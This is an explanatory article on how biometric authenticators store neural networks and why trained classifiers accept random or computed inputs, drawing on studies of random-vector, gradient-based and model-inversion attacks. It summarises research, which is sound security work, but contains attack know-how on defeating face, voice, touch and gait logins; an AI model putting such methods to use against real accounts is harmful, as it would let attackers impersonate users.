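# Stored neural networks in biometric authentication: how they expose systems to synthetic inputs, and what model secrecy changes

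## What a biometric authenticator stores and how it decides

Biometric authentication confirms a person's identity from their body or behaviour. Besides fingerprints and faces, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for federal logins, list voice, typing speed, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone. To log in, the user first claims an identity, by picking up a particular phone or typing an account name, and the system then checks a fresh sample against that person's record. Specialists call this verification; identification is the separate task of searching a whole database for an unknown face. The system creates the record at enrolment, when the user deliberately supplies samples, for instance by turning their head in front of a camera.

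Most current systems use machine learning for recognition, often a neural network. A network is a long, fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data until the outputs are correct often enough. The trained weights are stored in an ordinary file. A manufacturer can put the same file on every phone it sells, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the network on their own computer.

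### One login, from sensor to decision

*Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes a login with Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones and iPads. The camera checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. It projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, reads them back as a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. It digitally signs these images and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a subsystem on the device's main chip that is isolated from the main processor. A neural network there turns the images into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, and the enclave compares it with the representations from enrolment. Another network checks for attempts to fool the system with photos or masks.

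Systems that work from ordinary photographs need to prepare each image before it reaches the network. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes a detector that finds the face and an alignment step that rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a 2015 face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

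The prepared sample goes into the feature extractor, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, used a public FaceNet model that takes a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers, and returns 512 numbers. Their voice network returned 1,024. No single number in an embedding stands for a nose or a jawline. Training only adjusts the weights to bring the embeddings of two pictures of one person closer together and move those of different people farther apart.

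Comparison is then plain geometry. A common measure is cosine similarity,

s(x, t) = (x · t) / (|x| |t|),

where x is the new embedding and t is the template, the reference that the system stored at enrolment. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The template can be the average of several enrolment embeddings. The system accepts the user if s reaches a fixed value, the threshold, and rejects them otherwise.

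### The threshold and its two errors

No threshold classifies every login correctly. Light, pose, pressure and sensor noise differ between captures, so a user almost never reproduces the enrolled embedding exactly. Occasionally, a stranger's embedding is close to the enrolled one. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of the user's own attempts that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of other people's samples that it wrongly accepts. Machine learning papers usually use the terms "false reject rate" and "false positive rate" instead.

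In this invented example, a developer tests a system with 1,000 attempts by rightful users and 10,000 attempts by other people, and counts the errors at three settings.

| Threshold | Rightful users rejected | FNMR | Strangers accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | 670 of 10,000 | 6.7% |
| 0.30 | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 90 of 1,000 | 9% | 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% |

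Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.45 keeps out nearly all strangers but rejects rightful users ten times as often. At 0.30 both error rates are 2%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number. It is a poor guide to how anyone would run the system, since a threshold of 0.30 would let in one stranger in fifty.

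NIST requires a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or lower for every demographic group, at one fixed threshold, and recommends a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. The hypothetical system reaches the required FMR only at a threshold of 0.45, where it rejects 9% of genuine attempts. Moving the threshold cannot meet both targets, so the developer needs a better extractor.

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000 with Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID, its fingerprint reader. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. Enrolling additional appearances or fingerprints raises the chance to as much as 1 in 500,000 with two Face ID appearances and 1 in 10,000 with five fingerprints, because a stranger could match any of the stored templates by luck.

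All these rates concern strangers who present their own faces or fingers, which testers call zero-effort attempts. NIST restricts biometrics partly because the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A low FMR therefore does not show how often the system would accept an input that an attacker computed to fool it.

### A template or a classifier for each person

Face ID uses a template design, in which the developer trains one extractor for everybody and the system stores a template for each person. Apple trained its face networks on over a billion images, according to its *Facial matching security* page. Enrolment adds only representations of the new user's face, and the phone discards the images as soon as it has calculated those representations. It also keeps representations from some later unlocks, so the template can reflect gradual changes such as a growing beard. If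 a face narrowly fails to match and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, the phone captures the face again and adds the new representation to the template for a limited number of matches.

Many touch and gait systems instead use a separate classifier for each user. The developer trains it to distinguish that user from anybody else, using examples of the user's own behaviour and a selection of other people's. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt systems of this kind from existing datasets. The touch data came from 35 people who had borrowed phones for a prolonged period, and hand-designed formulas reduced each swipe to 27 features, such as its direction. The gait data covered 30 people, with 562 features per sample.

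The simplest classifier they trained, a linear support vector machine, shows what such a system keeps about a person. It accepts a swipe x when

w · x + b > 0,

where w is a list of 27 weights and b is a single number that shifts the boundary. The person's whole record is 28 numbers, and none of them is a measurement of a swipe. A deep network in the same role needs many more weights, and a random forest needs a set of decision trees, but in every case the record is a trained model. This changes what an input has to achieve. A template is a point, and the threshold allows a certain distance around it. A classifier draws a border through the space of possible samples, and anything on the user's side of the border passes.

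Neither shared models nor per-user classifiers are tied to a particular body part. *Moonwalk* (2024), a gait recogniser for headphones, uses one shared model for all users. It enrols a user from ten seconds of walking and reached an equal error rate (EER) of 2.3% with 50 participants. For faces, Zhao and colleagues took embeddings from the public FaceNet model and trained a separate classifier for each of 100 people. *BioMoTouch* (2026), which authenticates users by touch, also combines a shared extractor with a classifier for each user. Its EER stayed between 0.27% and 1.08% over five weeks.

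That looks far better than the 21% to 32.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured for single swipes, but I would not read much into comparisons between touch studies.

*FETA* (2022), a review of touch authentication with a new dataset of 515 users, lists six recurring faults in how researchers measure errors, and every published study had at least one. One fault directly affects per-user classifiers. Some researchers include the test attackers' samples in the training set as examples of "anybody else", so the classifier has trained on the people it must reject, and the EER comes out too low. Zhao and colleagues also tested this way and acknowledge that it improves the EER.

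| | Template design | Per-user classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all users | Extractor weights, usually the threshold | Feature formulas or extractor weights |
| Kept for each person | One or more templates | Classifier weights, sometimes a threshold |
| Needed at enrolment | A few samples of the user | Samples of the user, usually also of other people |

These items can be stored on a phone or on a server. Face ID data never leaves the device and is not included in backups. A bank or an employer that compares samples centrally holds the records of all its users in one place, and NIST recommends local comparison because central systems are open to attacks on a larger scale. In some systems, the phone runs the extractor and sends only the embedding to a server. According to Zhao and colleagues, this reduces the data sent for a 60 by 60 pixel image from roughly 10.8 kilobytes to as little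 as 512 bytes. The server also learns less about the user, but the extractor's weights are stored on a device that an attacker can buy.

### Where a false input can enter

In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a recording. The usual countermeasure is a check for signs of a living person. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a specification from the European standards body CEN available through iTeh Standards, restricts the term to replacing the captured sample before feature extraction. NIST's definition covers any untrusted biometric information that an attacker supplies to a program. The wider definition is more useful here because, if a server accepts embeddings from a phone, an attacker can also inject false data after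 feature extraction.

The entry point determines how much freedom the attacker has. A mask has to work despite lighting, distance and the camera's own processing. An attacker with access to the raw data can set every pixel, including patterns that no camera would record. An attacker with access to the embedding can submit numbers that no face would produce. A check for masks can still examine an injected picture, but it can't examine an embedding, which contains no picture.

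ISO/IEC 30107-1, the international standard on presentation attacks, lists nine points of attack. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, identifies three as the main ones: the capture device, the transmission of data, and the database or token that holds the references. An attacker who steals a reference can use it to build an input, though the theft alone does not log anyone in. Testing for injection is newer than testing for masks and photographs. The laboratory iBeta began offering it in June 2026, and ISO plans to publish its own standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

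Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to an input changes the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, or build an input against a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning the target accepts it too. Kilany and Mahfouz add a semi-white-box case, in which the attacker needs the weights only to train a generator of false inputs. A black-box attacker learns more from a system that returns its similarity score than from one that answers only yes or no.

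Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, partly because designers rarely publish their weights. That argument is weaker for systems that start from public models, as the face and voice systems of Zhao and colleagues did. An attacker could have every weight of such a system's extractor and still know nothing about the template or the classifier, so it makes sense to consider the secrecy of each component separately.

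### Why a biometric is not a password

A password system stores a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, and checks that it exactly matches the hash of whatever the user types. Changing one letter gives an unrelated hash. Hashing doesn't work for faces because two captures of the same face give slightly different embeddings, and therefore unrelated hashes. An ordinary matcher needs the template in a form that lets it measure closeness, although some cryptographic schemes protect the template during the comparison. Approximate matching also means that a whole region of inputs opens the account, rather than a single correct string as with a password.

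After a breach, a user can change a password but not a face or a fingerprint. According to NIST, template protection can make the stored reference revocable, but few such products are available. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) says that a compromised face or fingerprint itself "cannot be revoked". Biometric traits are not secret either, since anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from a glass, or capture an iris with a good enough camera. NIST therefore permits biometrics only together with a physical authenticator that the user holds, and requires every service to offer an alternative that does not use biometrics.

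## Why a trained classifier accepts inputs that resemble nobody

The false match rate (FMR) counts only real people's samples, but an attacker who can inject data can submit anything. The crudest choice is a list of random numbers. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for many trained classifiers, the chance of such a list passing is neither vanishingly small nor equal to the FMR. Researchers had previously assumed it was one or the other. In their worst case, the classifier accepted 3% of strangers' samples and 78% of random lists.

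### The acceptance region

A user's acceptance region is the set of all possible inputs that the system would accept as that user. Zhao and colleagues define it for the features, the numbers that reach the classifier, and scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. A sample with two features is then a point in a square, a sample with three is a point in a cube, and a sample with n features is a point in an n-dimensional cube. In symbols,

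A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept},

where f is the trained classifier.

If each feature is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the input is equally likely to land anywhere in the cube. The whole cube has a volume of 1, so the chance that the input lands in A is the volume of A. In the two-feature case, if A covers 0.3 of the square, 30% of random inputs pass. The attacker needs to know the number of features, their range and which account to try, but not which biometric the system checks.

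The FMR depends on the same region, but only on the parts where other people's samples fall. The region's volume gives every part equal weight, including those where no human sample ever falls.

A classifier can make no errors on real people's samples and still accept many random inputs. Suppose a single feature ranges from 0 to 1, and all the user's samples lie below 0.5 while everybody else's lie above it. A classifier that learns a border at 0.5 never rejects the user or accepts a stranger, so both measured error rates are zero. However, a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 passes half the time.

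Suppose a classifier uses one feature that ranges from 0 to 1. The user's samples lie between 0.1 and 0.2, and other people's lie between 0.7 and 0.8. A classifier that places its border in the middle of the gap accepts everything below 0.45. Uniformly random numbers from 0 to 1 therefore pass 45% of the time, although the user's samples cover only a tenth of the range.

### Why the empty space ends up on the user's side

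Each added feature shrinks the share of the feature space that a person's samples can fill. If the samples span at most half the range of every feature, they fill at most a quarter of the space with two features, an eighth with three, and 2⁻ⁿ with n. A face embedding has 512 numbers, so the samples fill at most 2⁻⁵¹² of its space, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵.

Real samples spread a little wider than that. Zhao and colleagues measured each face feature from the user's smallest value to the largest, a generous measure, and got an average volume of about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. A user whose samples covered about 65% of every feature's range would fill the same volume. The other people in the training data together filled about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the cube, so in practice a random vector never lands among anyone's samples.

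The acceptance region need not shrink along with the region the samples occupy. The paper proves this with an example in which only the first of n features separates the user from other people, with the border again at 0.5. A linear classifier that ignores the other features makes no errors and accepts half the cube, whether n is 1 or 512.

Ordinary training does not prevent a classifier from accepting inputs that resemble nobody. It adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, which is the total of its errors on the training samples. Parts of the cube that contain no samples don't affect the loss, whether the classifier accepts or rejects them. A classifier that accepts a small pocket around the user's samples can therefore have the same loss as one that accepts half the cube. Zhao and colleagues plotted one face feature in 100 equal bins. One user's 400 samples occupied 35 bins, the samples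 of ten other people occupied 50, and 24 bins were empty. If that feature is typical, a random vector has more than a hundred values in ranges that no face in the data produced.

Neural networks can also be very confident about inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyses the common type of network whose output is made of linear pieces. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a piece that extends forever, where a single linear formula gives the score. The score then normally keeps rising or falling with distance, so the network's confidence approaches 100%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra output class for "none of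 these" can prevent this. These theorems concern inputs at unlimited distance, while features scaled between 0 and 1 cannot go very far. They make confident errors far from the training data unsurprising, but they don't predict how often a given biometric system will make them.

### Sixteen systems and a million random vectors

Zhao and colleagues measured this by building a system for each combination of four biometrics (gait, touch, face and voice) and four types of classifier. The classifiers were the linear support vector machine (SVM) described earlier, which has a flat border; a radial SVM, which can curve its border around the data; a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote; and a deep neural network. The voice data came from online recordings of 118 celebrities, and the rest came from the gait, touch and face collections described above.

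For each user, the researchers trained a classifier on 70% of the samples, with about as many from other people as from the user, and measured the equal error rate (EER) on the remaining 30%. They then submitted one million random vectors to the classifier, using the threshold that gave the EER, and counted how many it accepted, averaging over 50 repetitions. Counting was the only practical way to estimate the size of the region a classifier accepts, because these regions are too complicated to calculate from the weights.

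Each cell of the table gives the FMR at the EER threshold, followed by the share of random vectors that passed.

| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16% / 24% | 14% / 18% | 9% / 3% | 21.5% / 20% |
| Touch | 32.5% / 49% | 26.5% / 41% | 21% / 23% | 32.5% / 30% |
| Face | 5% / 15% | 4% / 1% | 3% / 78% | 9.5% / 10% |
| Voice | 3% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 11.5% / 8% |

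The classifiers accepted random vectors more often than strangers' samples in 9 of the 16 set-ups, though the touch random forest and the face neural network were close to ties. The linear SVM did badly on all four biometrics. The worst result by far came from the random forest on faces, where an attacker would expect to get in with fewer than two attempts, even though that system had the lowest EER of the four face systems, at 3%.

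The table only partly supports the paper's starting hypothesis, that the size of the region depends on the training data and not on any weakness of a particular classifier. All types of classifier have the problem on some data, but on the same faces the share of accepted vectors ranged from 1% to 78% across classifiers, so the choice of classifier matters a great deal.

Even when a classifier accepts random vectors and strangers' faces at the same rate, random vectors are the greater threat. A stranger whose face is rejected once will probably be rejected again, since the face is the same, but each random vector is a new draw. Against a user whose acceptance region has a volume of 0.10, five random vectors give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of being accepted at least once, so a limit of five attempts protects that user poorly.

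A stricter threshold often does not help. Zhao and colleagues found that, for both SVMs and some of the neural networks, moving the threshold hardly changed the share of random vectors accepted. Many of the vectors evidently lay deep inside the user's side of the boundary rather than near it. The random forest behaved differently. Its score is the share of trees that vote for the user, and each tree trains on a different subset of the data, so the trees tend to disagree about regions with no training data. Zhao and colleagues showed in their conference slides that a different threshold cut the forest's 78% acceptance rate on faces to zero. The most alarming number in the table is therefore one of the easier ones to fix, although the fix rejects the rightful user more often.

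### Some users are far more exposed than others

The averages hide large differences between users. On voices, the random forest accepted an average of just 1% of random vectors, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user and about half and a third for two others. These three of the 118 users account for almost the whole average, and their error rates would not have raised concern. On gait, some users had acceptance regions that filled almost the entire cube at an FMR of around 20%. On touch, the acceptance rate for random vectors exceeded the FMR for more than half the users.

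To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues generated artificial data for 50 users with 50 features each, so they could control how much each user's samples varied. They first fixed the standard deviation of 49 users' samples at 0.2 and increased the remaining user's from 0.05 to 0.35. That user's measured error rates rose slightly, but the acceptance region grew to fill nearly the whole cube with all four types of classifier. The system-wide averages didn't change.

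Then they did the reverse, keeping the one user at 0.2 and changing everybody else. When the others' samples varied less than the user's, the region was large even though the error rates were minimal. It shrank as the others' samples spread out. This fits the picture of empty space, in which scattered samples of the user push the border outwards and only scattered samples of other people hold it back. A person who swipes erratically is more exposed than one who always swipes the same way, and an operator who looks only at error rates could not tell which customers are more exposed.

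Adding more people to the training data helped only a little. As the number of artificial users rose from 25 to 150, the average acceptance region became slightly smaller and the false match rate (FMR) slightly larger. More samples of the same kind leave most of the cube empty, so the same paper's remedy is to add artificial noise vectors to the training set and label them as strangers.

### Random images and random swipes

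So far the attacker has submitted features directly, but many systems accept only raw data and run the extractor themselves, which limits what can reach the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested this case on faces and touch. They ran 100,000 images of random coloured pixels through the FaceNet extractor, and they made 100,000 artificial swipes in which each position depended on the previous ones and stayed within the bounds of a phone screen.

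| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random face images accepted | 12% | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Random swipes accepted | 45% | 40% | 18% | 32% |

The swipes were accepted about as often as random features. The faces reversed the earlier ranking of two classifiers. The radial SVM, which had accepted 1% of random vectors, accepted 9% of random images, more than twice its FMR, while the random forest's acceptance rate fell from 78% to 2%. A classifier that passes a test with random features may therefore fail one with random images, and vice versa.

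The extractor maps random images to one tiny region of the cube. Their embeddings filled about 5 × 10⁻³⁹⁰ of its volume and overlapped with hardly any user's own samples. The classifiers therefore had no training samples from which to learn which side of the decision boundary this region belongs on. Each user's classifier probably accepts either almost all random images or almost none, in which case an average acceptance rate of 9% would mean that about nine accounts in a hundred open to almost any random image.

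The face detection and alignment usual in real systems would hinder this attack. Zhao and colleagues skipped that step because static contains no face to align. Their results for images apply to an attacker who can insert a picture after the face detector, or to a system that continues when the detector finds nothing.

### Later replications and the limits of the evidence

Two groups repeated the random-vector test in 2022. In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) used the same four types of classifier on three sets of gait recordings. On the recordings that Zhao and colleagues had used, the average acceptance region was 12% of the cube, compared with an average of 16% for the four gait results in the 2020 table. The average was 4.75% for 55 people who walked with a phone in their pocket and 7.75% for 40 people with a smartwatch. On both of these new datasets, at least one classifier accepted no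 random vectors, while the worst accepted 9.68% and 18.9% respectively. The effect therefore appeared in all three datasets, but its size in one dataset does not predict its size in another.

In *GANTouch*, Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) trained four types of touch classifier on the swipes of 117 people, joining five consecutive swipes into each sample. The classifiers accepted 7% to 12% of other people's samples and 9% to 27% of random vectors. They also accepted strangers from three other datasets more often than strangers from the main dataset. This fits the account above, because only the other users in the main dataset had served as training examples of "anybody else".

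Neither replication covers faces or voices, so the figures for those rest on the 2020 experiments. Those experiments tested systems rebuilt from published designs and public models, not commercial products. Zhao and colleagues argue that real systems are built in a similar way, citing a patent application for face verification and companies that sell face embeddings as a service. This makes it plausible that systems in use have the weakness, but it doesn't show that any particular product does.

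Their systems were also much less accurate than a phone's face unlock. The lowest EER in the table is 2%, while NIST asks for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. A product that meets this standard probably uses far more training data, and the table doesn't show what its acceptance region would be.

Training on equal numbers of samples from the user and from others probably made the acceptance regions larger than they would be with many more strangers in the training set. But the test strangers also appeared in the training data, which Zhao and colleagues expect made the regions smaller, so this choice should not have exaggerated the problem.

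The attacker needs a way to submit data by program, such as a misconfigured server interface or a tampered phone component that feeds the system false readings. If the attacker has only the ordinary camera or touchscreen, the figures for random vectors do not apply, and the FMR is again the better guide to what a casual impostor can do.

### Why a template resists random embeddings

A system that stores a template and compares embeddings by cosine similarity accepts every embedding within a certain angle of the template, so its acceptance region has a very different shape from a trained classifier's. With a threshold of 0.3, that angle is about 72 degrees. An angle that wide takes in a large share of all directions in two or three dimensions, but only about two in a trillion in 512 dimensions.

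The reason is a basic fact of high-dimensional geometry, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, explains by treating one of the two vectors as the north pole. Let the template point to the pole, and scale the random vector to length 1. Its cosine similarity to the template is then simply its height along the polar axis, one of its 512 coordinates. The squares of all 512 coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/512 on average. The typical size of a coordinate is therefore

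1 / √512 ≈ 0.044.

Since positive and negative values are equally likely, the similarity of a random embedding to the template averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.044. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore 0.3 / 0.044 ≈ 6.8 standard deviations above the average. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the precise distribution of such angles and the smallest angle to expect among many random vectors.

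A similarity threshold of 0.3 is realistic. The ArcFace thresholds listed in *HYDRO* (2026) correspond to similarities of 0.24 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.31 at 1 in 10,000 and 0.38 at 1 in 100,000. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) uses 0.356 for ArcFace at 1 in 10,000. The most lenient cosine threshold in the *HYDRO* list is 0.20, for two other face networks at 1 in 1,000. Even at that threshold, a random direction in 512 dimensions passes only about 3 times in a million.

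Random vectors match a template much less often than real strangers do, because embeddings of real faces do not spread evenly over all directions. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the similarity between different people on four standard face networks, two and a half times the figure for random directions. The developer has to set the threshold high enough to keep out the most similar strangers. For a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, only the most easily confused pairs of people determine the threshold (*Contamination at the Operating Point*, 2026). That threshold excludes random directions by a wide margin. The FMR therefore overstates the danger from random vectors when the system uses a template, whereas it understated that danger for many of the trained classifiers.

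Zhao and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 50 users and 50 features, using the average of each user's samples as the template. The cosine matcher accepted almost no random vectors, but it had a higher EER than the linear SVM, the radial SVM and the random forest. This is unsurprising because a trained classifier can learn to give more weight to the features that set a user apart, while cosine similarity treats all features alike.

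How much accuracy a system loses by comparing distances instead of using a trained classifier depends on the features. Mo and Kumar cite a gait experiment in which distance matching was correct 79.1% of the time and trained classifiers 92.7%, although the two methods also split the recordings differently. The loss is probably much smaller with face networks, since FaceNet was more than 99% accurate when comparing distances.

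One later test, in *Beyond Gaze Points* (2024), used data from 30 real people. The paper describes a headset login that compares eye movements and brainwaves by distance, and tests it with one million random vectors of 32 values between 0 and 1. These vectors were significantly farther from the users' records than human impostors' samples were, so an attacker would have a better chance of being accepted by wearing the headset than by submitting random vectors.

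The calculation with 0.044 holds only if the numbers in an embedding are as often negative as positive. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because all their entries are positive. If a developer rescales embeddings to that range before comparing them, a threshold of 0.3 would accept almost any pair, and the right threshold would be much closer to 1.

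It also matters that the vectors being compared are random. The extractor maps all images of static to nearly the same vector, which could be more similar to a given template than a random vector would be. Zhao and colleagues tested cosine matching only with random features, and all their results for images of static come from trained classifiers.

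## What stored weights add to an attack

An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate how changing any number in the input would change the score, so they don't have to guess with random vectors and images like the attacker described so far.

### Training, with the weights held still

Developers train a network with a calculation called back-propagation. They feed in an example, measure the error at the output, and work backwards through the layers to find how much the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. The list of these changes is called the gradient. They then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with other examples.

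A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the backward calculation used in training can also measure how sensitive the output is to each number in the input. An attacker can use these sensitivities to change the input while keeping the weights fixed.

Researchers first used this to look inside networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes starting from a blank image and adjusting the pixels to maximize the network's score for a chosen class, with a penalty that keeps the pixel values small. The resulting picture shows what the network has learned to associate with that class. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same method to single units inside a network. According to that paper, one advantage of the method is that it separates the features that cause a response from those that merely tend to occur alongside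 them.

Any software that can train a neural network can do the calculation, but doing it exactly requires the whole network. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) writes the gradient as a product whose last factor is the effect of the input on the first layer. Without that layer's weights, an attacker can find out what the second layer should receive but not which input would produce it.

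### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has two features, weights (3, −1) and a bias of −1, and accepts any input with a positive score:

score = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1.

The input (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.8, so the classifier rejects it. Raising x₁ by a small amount raises the score by three times that amount, while raising x₂ by a small amount lowers the score by that amount. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore (3, −1), the same as the weights. Adding 0.1 times the weights to the input gives (0.5, 0.3), which scores 1.5 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so the classifier accepts it.

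Random guessing would also succeed about half the time here, because the acceptance region covers exactly half of the unit square. A step of the same length from (0.2, 0.4) in a random direction succeeds about one time in five.

The advantage of a calculated direction over a random one grows with the number of features. For example, a linear score might cover 10,304 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up to a rise of 103. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 1, up or down. The ratio between the two changes, roughly 100, is the square root of the number of pixels.

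Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this square-root relationship holds for linear classifiers in general. If the shortest change that alters the decision has length r, a change in a random direction typically needs a length of about r√d, where d is the number of inputs. They extended the result to classifiers with slightly curved borders, and their estimates agreed closely with measurements on image networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as a calculated change.

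Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the best change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about r√(d/m). If m is one hundredth of d, the change needs to be only about ten times as long as the best change in the full space, so controlling a small part of the input still gives an attacker much of the benefit.

An embedding can be close to the border of the acceptance region even when that region is tiny. Random embeddings almost never match a template, but a straight line leads to the template from any starting embedding. Such a region therefore protects a system much less against someone who can calculate its location than against blind guessing.

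A deep network's gradient changes with the input, so the attacker has to recalculate it after every small step, and the search can stall at a point where no small change helps. Random forests have no useful gradient, because a slight change in a feature usually leaves every tree's vote the same. But an attacker who has the trees can read from their branches which ranges of values lead to acceptance.

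The weights also let the attacker avoid limits on login attempts. The attacker runs the whole search on their own computer and sees the exact score at every step, even if the real system returns only yes or no. A phone that locks after five failed attempts counts only the inputs submitted to it, and the attacker may need to submit just one.

### Why the result need not look like the person

The search stops when the score crosses the threshold, and nothing in it pushes the input towards a real sample of the user. In the two-feature example, it stopped just past the border, regardless of where the user's samples were. Inputs that don't resemble the user can score high for the same reason that random vectors can.

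In *Hacking Neural Networks*, a tutorial for security staff, Kissner (2019) explains that a network trained on sparse data retains only a vague record of that data. Attempts to recover the original samples therefore mostly yield inputs that the network accepts but that look nothing like the samples. Such inputs don't expose private photographs, but Kissner points out that one is enough to get an attacker past a scanner if the network takes it for the company's chief executive.

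The tutorial's exercises use toy models that Kissner describes as simplified stand-ins for real products. Its iris scanner is a classifier with outputs such as "access granted", a design Kissner calls impractical because every new user would require retraining. He also describes a more sensible design, which compares a new iris with a stored reference. The argument that an attacker needs only an input the scanner accepts applies to both designs, but the exercises do not show how hard it would be to find such an input for a commercial scanner.

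Larger experiments support the argument. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined attempts to reconstruct people's faces from networks trained on those faces. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second network, trained on the same people, also recognises it as the target. Ho and colleagues instead showed a multimodal language model each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, the model confirmed 94% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 4% of the others.

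In one set-up, the success rate was 91% by the usual measure and 28% by the new judge, so most of the "successful" reconstructions did not show the person. The researchers then submitted only the reconstructions that failed on likeness to the second network, which accepted 89% of them, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers. The search had therefore found features that the networks use as evidence of identity but a viewer would not.

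The gap varied widely across the 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues examined. The share of reconstructions that actually showed the target ranged from under 2% to about 80%. They conclude that earlier studies overstated the loss of privacy. The results are less reassuring for authentication, because an attacker can still open the account with a picture of the wrong face if the matcher accepts it.

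*DiffMI* (2025), which reconstructs faces from embeddings, argues that an extractor that reliably tells people apart must also be invertible, and that an image recovered by inverting it must resemble the person. The results of Ho and colleagues suggest that resemblance is not guaranteed, although they studied classifiers for fixed lists of people rather than extractors. How closely a face can be rebuilt from a stored template is a separate question, because that attack starts from a leaked record.

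### From reconstructed faces to eyeglass frames

Model inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a model. It began with medicine in 2014, when Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer a patient's genetic marker. They tried each possible value of the marker and chose the one that best explained the recommended dose. This method works only if the unknown value has few possibilities. A small black-and-white face image has 10,304 pixels, so trying every combination of pixel values is impossible.

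Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used the gradient to search for inputs instead of trying every value. They trained three small networks to recognise 40 people from seven pictures of each. Given only the model and a person's label, they searched for the image that the network gave that label with the highest confidence. They then asked online workers to pick the person out of five photographs or say that the person was not there. For the simplest network, 75% of the answers were correct, compared with less than 20% for guessing.

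The simplest network was the least accurate, with an error rate of 7.5%, and inverting the two more accurate ones gave fainter or blurrier faces. This fits poorly with the claim in *DiffMI* that better recognition makes a model easier to invert. But the networks also differed in structure, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* cites other findings that inversion works better on models with greater predictive power and on models that have learned their training examples too closely.

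The 2015 experiments also show how much time the weights save an attacker. With them, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds for the simplest network and about 11 and 21 minutes for the other two. Without them, Fredrikson and colleagues had to estimate the gradient by changing pixels one by one and watching the confidence, which takes about two queries per pixel. At 70 milliseconds a query, each step of the search takes about 24 minutes. The larger networks needed thousands of steps, so the researchers estimated that reconstructing a single face would take 50 to 80 days. Later methods search more efficiently, and *DiffMI* notes that queries alone can recover the structure of a face, so the estimate applies to the 2015 method and is not a lower limit for other attacks.

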